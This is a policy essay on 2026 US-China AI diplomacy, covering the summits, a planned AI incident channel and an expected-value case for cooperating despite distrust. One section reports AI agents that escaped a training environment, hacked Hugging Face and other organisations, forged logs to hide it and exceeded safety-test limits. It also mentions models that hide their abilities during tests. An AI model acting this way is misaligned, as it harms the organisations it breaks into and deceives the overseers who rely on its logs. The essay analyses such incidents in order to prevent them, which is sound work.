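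Russia next invoked a provision of the convention, never used before, that lets a member complain to the Security Council. On 2 November 2022 only Russia and China voted for a Russian proposal that the council investigate. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained, so the proposal would have failed even without the three countries' vetoes. The vote shows that Russia had failed to persuade countries such as India, Brazil and Kenya that its evidence justified an investigation, but it does not prove the charge false, since governments vote for political reasons.

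The American public case against Russia also relies on unpublished intelligence, but Moscow has admitted to a past offensive programme and kept its military laboratories closed to inspectors. The Ukrainian laboratories have no comparable history. China has a better argument when it calls for a verification system under the convention, because the United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001. Such a system might have given both countries a way to test their accusations.

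## The American-Chinese talks on AI in 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits in 2026, while their governments were accusing each other of hacking. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel through which either government could quickly warn the other of a serious AI incident. Supporters and critics disagree about how far the United States can safely cooperate with a rival that may be preparing attacks.

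### Three summits

During the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", meaning that criminals, terrorists and others who don't work for a government should not obtain the most powerful AI models. Foreign Minister Wang Yi's long account of the summit, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), covered trade, Taiwan, Iran and student exchanges but did not mention AI. Four days later a ministry spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China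 and the U.S.*, from Tsinghua University's CISS centre, also describes the outcome as a dialogue. That is a weaker commitment than the protocol Bessent described, because it only requires the governments to talk, not to adopt any practices.

The two governments took most of the summer to arrange the talks. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reports that in early September, sources told Reuters to expect a meeting mid-month, but a White House official said none was planned. Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that at that meeting, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

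After the Washington summit, both governments published lists of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose passage on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

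| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors (Bessent) | An "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI |
| Washington, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026"; a channel for "SI incidents" | "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026"; a channel for "AI incidents" |
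| Shenzhen, November | Humans "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (Bessent) | Both countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI "under human control" |

The September texts are nearly identical in substance. The purpose of the dialogue in both is to exchange views on "risks and benefits". Neither passage on AI mentions non-state actors, the reason Bessent had given for the talks in May.

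According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. The Chinese ministry continued to write "AI". The name hardly matters, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about agreements that only one government reports.

That caution applies to the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and called this one of the trip's main achievements. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains only Xi's general remark about human control and does not mention military AI. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions", but also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A drone that chose its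 own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

In Lima in 2024, the Chinese and American presidents set a precedent by agreeing that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese scholar Zheng Lefeng calls that agreement largely symbolic, but he also takes it as proof that the two rivals can agree on dangers neither will accept. His essay appears in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in unofficial talks.

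The new dialogue's next exchange was also due in November. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's remarks, as AsiaOne reported them, mention the dialogue or the incident channel. Officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the fate of their trade truce there, and mentions no plans for AI.

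### What the channel still lacks

In September the two governments agreed "to establish" a channel, which may not exist yet. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. The published texts also do not specify who would answer a call, how quickly they would have to reply, or what would happen afterwards. Bessent led the American preparations. The Chinese side might choose Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade talks with Bessent, or Ding Xuexiang, a more senior official who coordinates technology policy, but neither man would be on duty to answer calls overnight.

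Communication lines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, calls went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese military plane collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the line between the two defence ministries require 48 hours' notice, and China left that line unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. The recommendations add that the people on these lines lack the expertise to judge an AI incident and that the two governments have no shared definitions.

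In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese announcement as light on details. A military communication line could help if an AI system operated a weapon, but officers would know little about an accident in a private company's data centre.

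Choosing the threshold for reporting will be difficult. If the two governments had to report every misbehaving agent to each other, officials would soon stop reading the reports. If they had to report only attacks that endangered national security, they might spend days deciding whether an incident qualified. They also could not wait to learn its cause, which investigators usually find out last. A more practical rule might require notice whenever an AI system from one country has entered important networks in the other without permission, whoever or whatever sent it.

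In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum modelled on the two militaries' talks about encounters at sea. They argue that such forums last if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides find them useful. Regular meetings alone are not enough, since those held under the 2015 agreement on cyber theft stopped within a few years.

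### A common enemy

In the Brookings essays, Kyle Chan argues that both countries want to keep criminals and terrorists from using AI against power grids, banks or public health. He proposes common rules on what models should refuse to do, so that attackers cannot switch to the country with the weaker rules. He also wants the two governments to set up emergency lines and share information about people who try to misuse models. Another contributor, Qi Haotian, writes that preventing such harm serves each country's own security and is not a concession to a rival. Qi recommends starting with small, separate projects that do not require agreement on political values.

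In *From Geneva*, Hass and Edelman also name cyber and biological risks among the two countries' shared concerns. Zheng agrees but doubts that two governments can do enough, because models spread much more easily than nuclear material. He wants them to take their agreements to the United Nations. The White House would resist this. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said after the September summit that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump rejected global regulation again on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

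The argument that the United States and China share an interest is strongest for attacks that neither government wants anyone to carry out, such as the release of a contagious pathogen. It is weaker for hacking, because states sometimes protect or hire criminal hackers. Either government might report a group as criminals and then learn that it works for the other government.

Open-weight models make Bessent's goal in May hard to reach. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the two governments had agreed to their dialogue. A protocol that kept powerful models from non-state actors would have to restrict open-weight releases, which neither September text mentions. The two governments could still cooperate on defences, for example by warning infrastructure operators about attacks that a newly published model makes easier.

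Some former American officials defend the talks on narrower grounds. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, who says that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. She regards dialogue as self-preservation and mentions learning about Chinese vulnerabilities and even how to exploit them. Her argument does not depend on Chinese goodwill. But Chinese officials can use the same meetings to learn about American weaknesses, so the benefit depends on which side reveals more.

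### Does American strength make the talks possible?

Bessent argued in May that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of this lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also wanted to start from "US best practices, US values" and "roll those out to the world" (Newswav, *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*).

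Reports that Mythos alarmed officials in Beijing support his explanation, but they support the idea of a common danger equally well, because a model that could break into Chinese networks would worry Beijing whichever country had built it. The two governments had also held a round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, two years before Mythos. Those talks produced little, so they do not show which explanation is right.

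A better test is whether Beijing stays interested in talks as Chinese models improve. It should lose interest if it is talking only because it is behind, but not if it fears accidents and terrorists. So far Xi has continued to call for coordination, but only a few months have passed. Chinese progress also gives Washington a reason to talk. The September agenda that Reuters described included American worries about a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos.

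Wang Yi rejects negotiating from superiority. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he says that fairness between the two countries means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". A government that is behind has an obvious interest in taking this position. Bessent and Wang can still both support a warning line, since neither has to change his view of the competition to use one.

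### The fear that Beijing will exploit the talks

Critics reply that China uses safety talks to gain an advantage. Remler bases this charge on China's political system and its use of the word "safety". Semafor found that American opinion on the talks did not divide neatly by party, and that some sceptics thought a dialogue could backfire. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted to see the details.

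China could gain from the talks in several ways. Its officials might learn what American models can do, or delay American restrictions by promising progress. They might also ask for advanced chips in return for cooperation on safety, though the talks had not ended American chip restrictions by the time of the Shenzhen meeting. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

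American officials also accuse Chinese developers of training their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing this with its K3 model. If he is right, American companies have reason to worry that their Chinese counterparts might use what they learn in technical exchanges to build competing products. This commercial risk would exist even if Beijing had no plans to attack anyone.

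China could answer some of the criticism by requiring its leading AI developers to publish safety test results. Concordia found that only five of ten such developers had published results with any release over the previous year, according to a column in the Jewish World Review. A requirement would be better evidence of concern about safety than another summit statement, and foreigners could check some of the results on models they can download.

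The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* recommends low expectations because recent talks between the two countries have produced little besides frustration. But it argues that these talks could prepare the way for more serious coordination later. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value each places on AI for global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

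### When a runaway agent looks like an attack

Other analysts would begin with the incident line and leave larger questions for later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before a crisis requires it. An earlier Lawfare article argued that governments need ways to contain AI incidents as well as prevent them, and that hotlines can help.

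Events in 2026 made their case much stronger. In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and forged logs to hide it. According to the German Marshall Fund, they had broken out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI too. Other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for agents. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations in July. Testers also caught Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 acting outside the limits of safety tests.

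If the 700 agents had entered a Chinese port's network instead, investigators there would have found hundreds of coordinated intruders, signs of an American model and forged logs. This would fit an NSA operation, and the forged logs might look like professionals covering their tracks. Chinese analysts would also already consider American hacking likely. The best evidence of an accident would be in OpenAI's records, which Beijing could not see. American investigators would have the same problem if agents based on a Chinese model turned up in a water utility, a sector where they have already found Chinese state hackers.

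A quick message could prevent such a mistake. The American government could identify the agents, explain how to recognise and block them, and say whether OpenAI had managed to stop them. Chinese defenders could immediately test much of this by trying the advice on their own network.

However, a government that had ordered the attack could also blame a runaway agent, so Beijing would have to judge the message by its timing and content. If Washington sent it before anyone in China had noticed the intrusion, with enough detail to remove the agents, it would be giving up any access it had gained, which spies would rarely want to do. An explanation that arrived only after China had complained, without technical details, would be little more convincing than a denial.

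Chan describes a different kind of misunderstanding, in which a terrorist or criminal group makes its attack look like the other country's. A channel would help here too, but less, because the accused government might know nothing about the attack. It could offer to search its companies' records, but the victim would have to decide whether to believe what it reported.

The 2026 incidents also show that a line between governments helps only if the governments learn of incidents in time. Reuters revealed in September that the German website had been hijacked months earlier, and Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only after they had happened. For a warning system to work, developers would have to monitor their agents closely and report an escape within hours. OpenAI called in September for secure channels between governments and infrastructure operators. If both countries had such channels,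 their officials would have information about incidents to pass to each other.

### When cooperation pays despite distrust

A government does not always have to know a rival's intentions before it cooperates. It can compare what cooperation might save with what it would lose if the rival exploited it:

net value = (chance of averting the loss × size of the loss) − (chance of exploitation × cost if exploited)

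Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious AI incident would do 100 units of harm to a country. A warning to its rival has a 5% chance of averting that harm, so its expected benefit is 5 units. If the rival exploits the warning, for example by working out how the sender detected the problem, the sender loses at most 2 units. The warning therefore has a net expected benefit of at least 3 units, even if the rival is certain to exploit it.

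Sharing methods for testing how well a model can attack computer systems has a 10% chance of averting the same loss, so it is worth 10. But the rival might use the methods to build better weapons, and the country would then lose 40. Sharing gains the country 6 on average if the chance of this is 10%, but loses it 10 if the chance is 50%. It benefits the country on average only if the chance is below 25%.

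| Measure | Expected saving | Cost if exploited | Pays if exploitation is less likely than | What a government could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of an incident | 5 | 2 | Pays at any probability | Whether the incident is real |
| Companies exchange information about attackers | 6 | 10 | 60% | Whether the information matches its own companies' records |
| Sharing attack-testing methods | 10 | 40 | 25% | Whether the methods work |
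| Mutual restraint | 30, if the rival complies | 90 | 25% | Very little without inspections |

The calculation for restraint is slightly different, because a rival that cheats also removes the benefit. With the other measures, a rival might exploit what it learns and still help prevent the incident, since the incident would hurt it too.

Nobody can measure these probabilities, and changing them could reverse most of the answers. The method is still useful because it shows how precise a government's estimates need to be. An official who puts the chance of exploitation between 30% and 50% can approve the exchange between companies and refuse to share attack methods without a more exact estimate.

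### Warnings

The case for warnings holds even if the numbers change a lot. As long as the worst possible harm to the sender from a warning stays below 5, the sender benefits overall, regardless of the rival's intentions. The sender can usually limit the harm by choosing what to disclose. For example, it can describe the agents' behaviour without disclosing the secret source that revealed them.

Some warnings would do more harm to the sender. If an American agency were using a software flaw to spy on China, telling Beijing that runaway agents were exploiting the same flaw would end that access. The agency might rate this loss at 10, in which case the warning would be worth sending only if exploitation were less than 50% likely. Officials should therefore agree in advance on a minimum message that neither side would hesitate to send.

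Another danger is that one government might send a false warning to frighten the other into shutting down a network, or to see how it responds. The receiver can limit the harm by checking the warning before it acts, and it will learn over time whether the warnings are usually true. It cannot check as easily whether the other side has kept quiet about an incident, so a lack of messages might mean that there were no incidents or that nobody reported them.

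### Shared testing

Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the two governments start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks, much as carmakers crash-test cars before selling them. As a sign that this is possible, it notes that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for such risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

Whether this is safe depends on what the two sides share. If an American testing method included a new way to break into networks, the chance that Chinese state hackers would use it would probably be far above 25%. American hackers might do the same with a Chinese method. Either government would be unwise to share attack techniques the other does not already have.

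For biological weapons, there is much less evidence that either state would exploit the methods, but the harm could be far greater. If the harm were 400 instead of 40, sharing would be worthwhile only if exploitation were less than 2.5% likely. The public evidence about China's biological work is not enough to justify that much confidence. Chinese analysts could say the same about American work they cannot inspect.

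But the two governments could avoid the problem by sharing less. They could discuss how many times to repeat a test, how to stop an agent from escaping, or how to detect a model that hides its ability during a test. Such advice would do little to help a hostile programme. Each side could also keep its dangerous questions secret, test the other's published models and exchange only the scores. If the benefit is given an invented value of 4 and the drawbacks a value of 2, each side would gain from this limited exchange whatever its rival intended. Scores for closed models would still be difficult to check.

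### Exchanges between companies

Reuters reported in September that the United States had suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. One company might tell another that a criminal group it had banned was moving to other models, and describe how the group worked. The second company could then search its own records for the same behaviour. If many tips proved useless, it would have little reason to keep checking them.

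This kind of exchange depends partly on judging intent. The group might secretly work for the receiving company's government, which could then warn the group. Describing how the first company caught the group would also help other hackers avoid detection. Given China's intelligence law, an American company should assume that the Chinese government can read whatever it sends. Chinese companies have reason to be similarly cautious, since American developers also report to the US government.

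The two governments could reduce the danger by exchanging information only about groups that both already regard as enemies. They could also begin with information that is nearly public, and share more only if the other side's contributions proved useful. This resembles Qi's advice to build trust through small projects. Such a limited exchange would not help against an unknown group with no identified sponsor, the case in which investigators would most want the other country's records.

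### Mutual restraint

Restraint would mean both countries giving up something they could otherwise do, such as developing more powerful models at full speed. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace so that safety research could catch up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company was slowing down. Trump rejected calls to slow development and wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Anthropic had acknowledged in June that any pause would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce.

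A wrong judgement about the rival does the most harm here. If one country slows down and the other secretly continues, the first loses the benefit and falls behind. Inspections could reduce that harm. If they exposed cheating early enough to cut the harm from 90 to 20, restraint would be worthwhile as long as cheating was less than 60% likely, instead of 25%. The nuclear treaties worked partly this way, but Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings essays, points out that computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make traditional weapons easier to monitor.

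The promise Bessent described in Shenzhen is also a form of restraint, and it is almost impossible to check from outside. An observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program made the decision. Even so, each military has its own reason to keep a person in charge, because a faulty program could start an unwanted war. As long as that reason is strong, each side can keep the promise while giving up little and without trusting the other. If commanders came to believe that an automated force would win because it reacted faster, keeping the promise could put their own side at a disadvantage, and each side would have to judge whether the other still meant to keep it.
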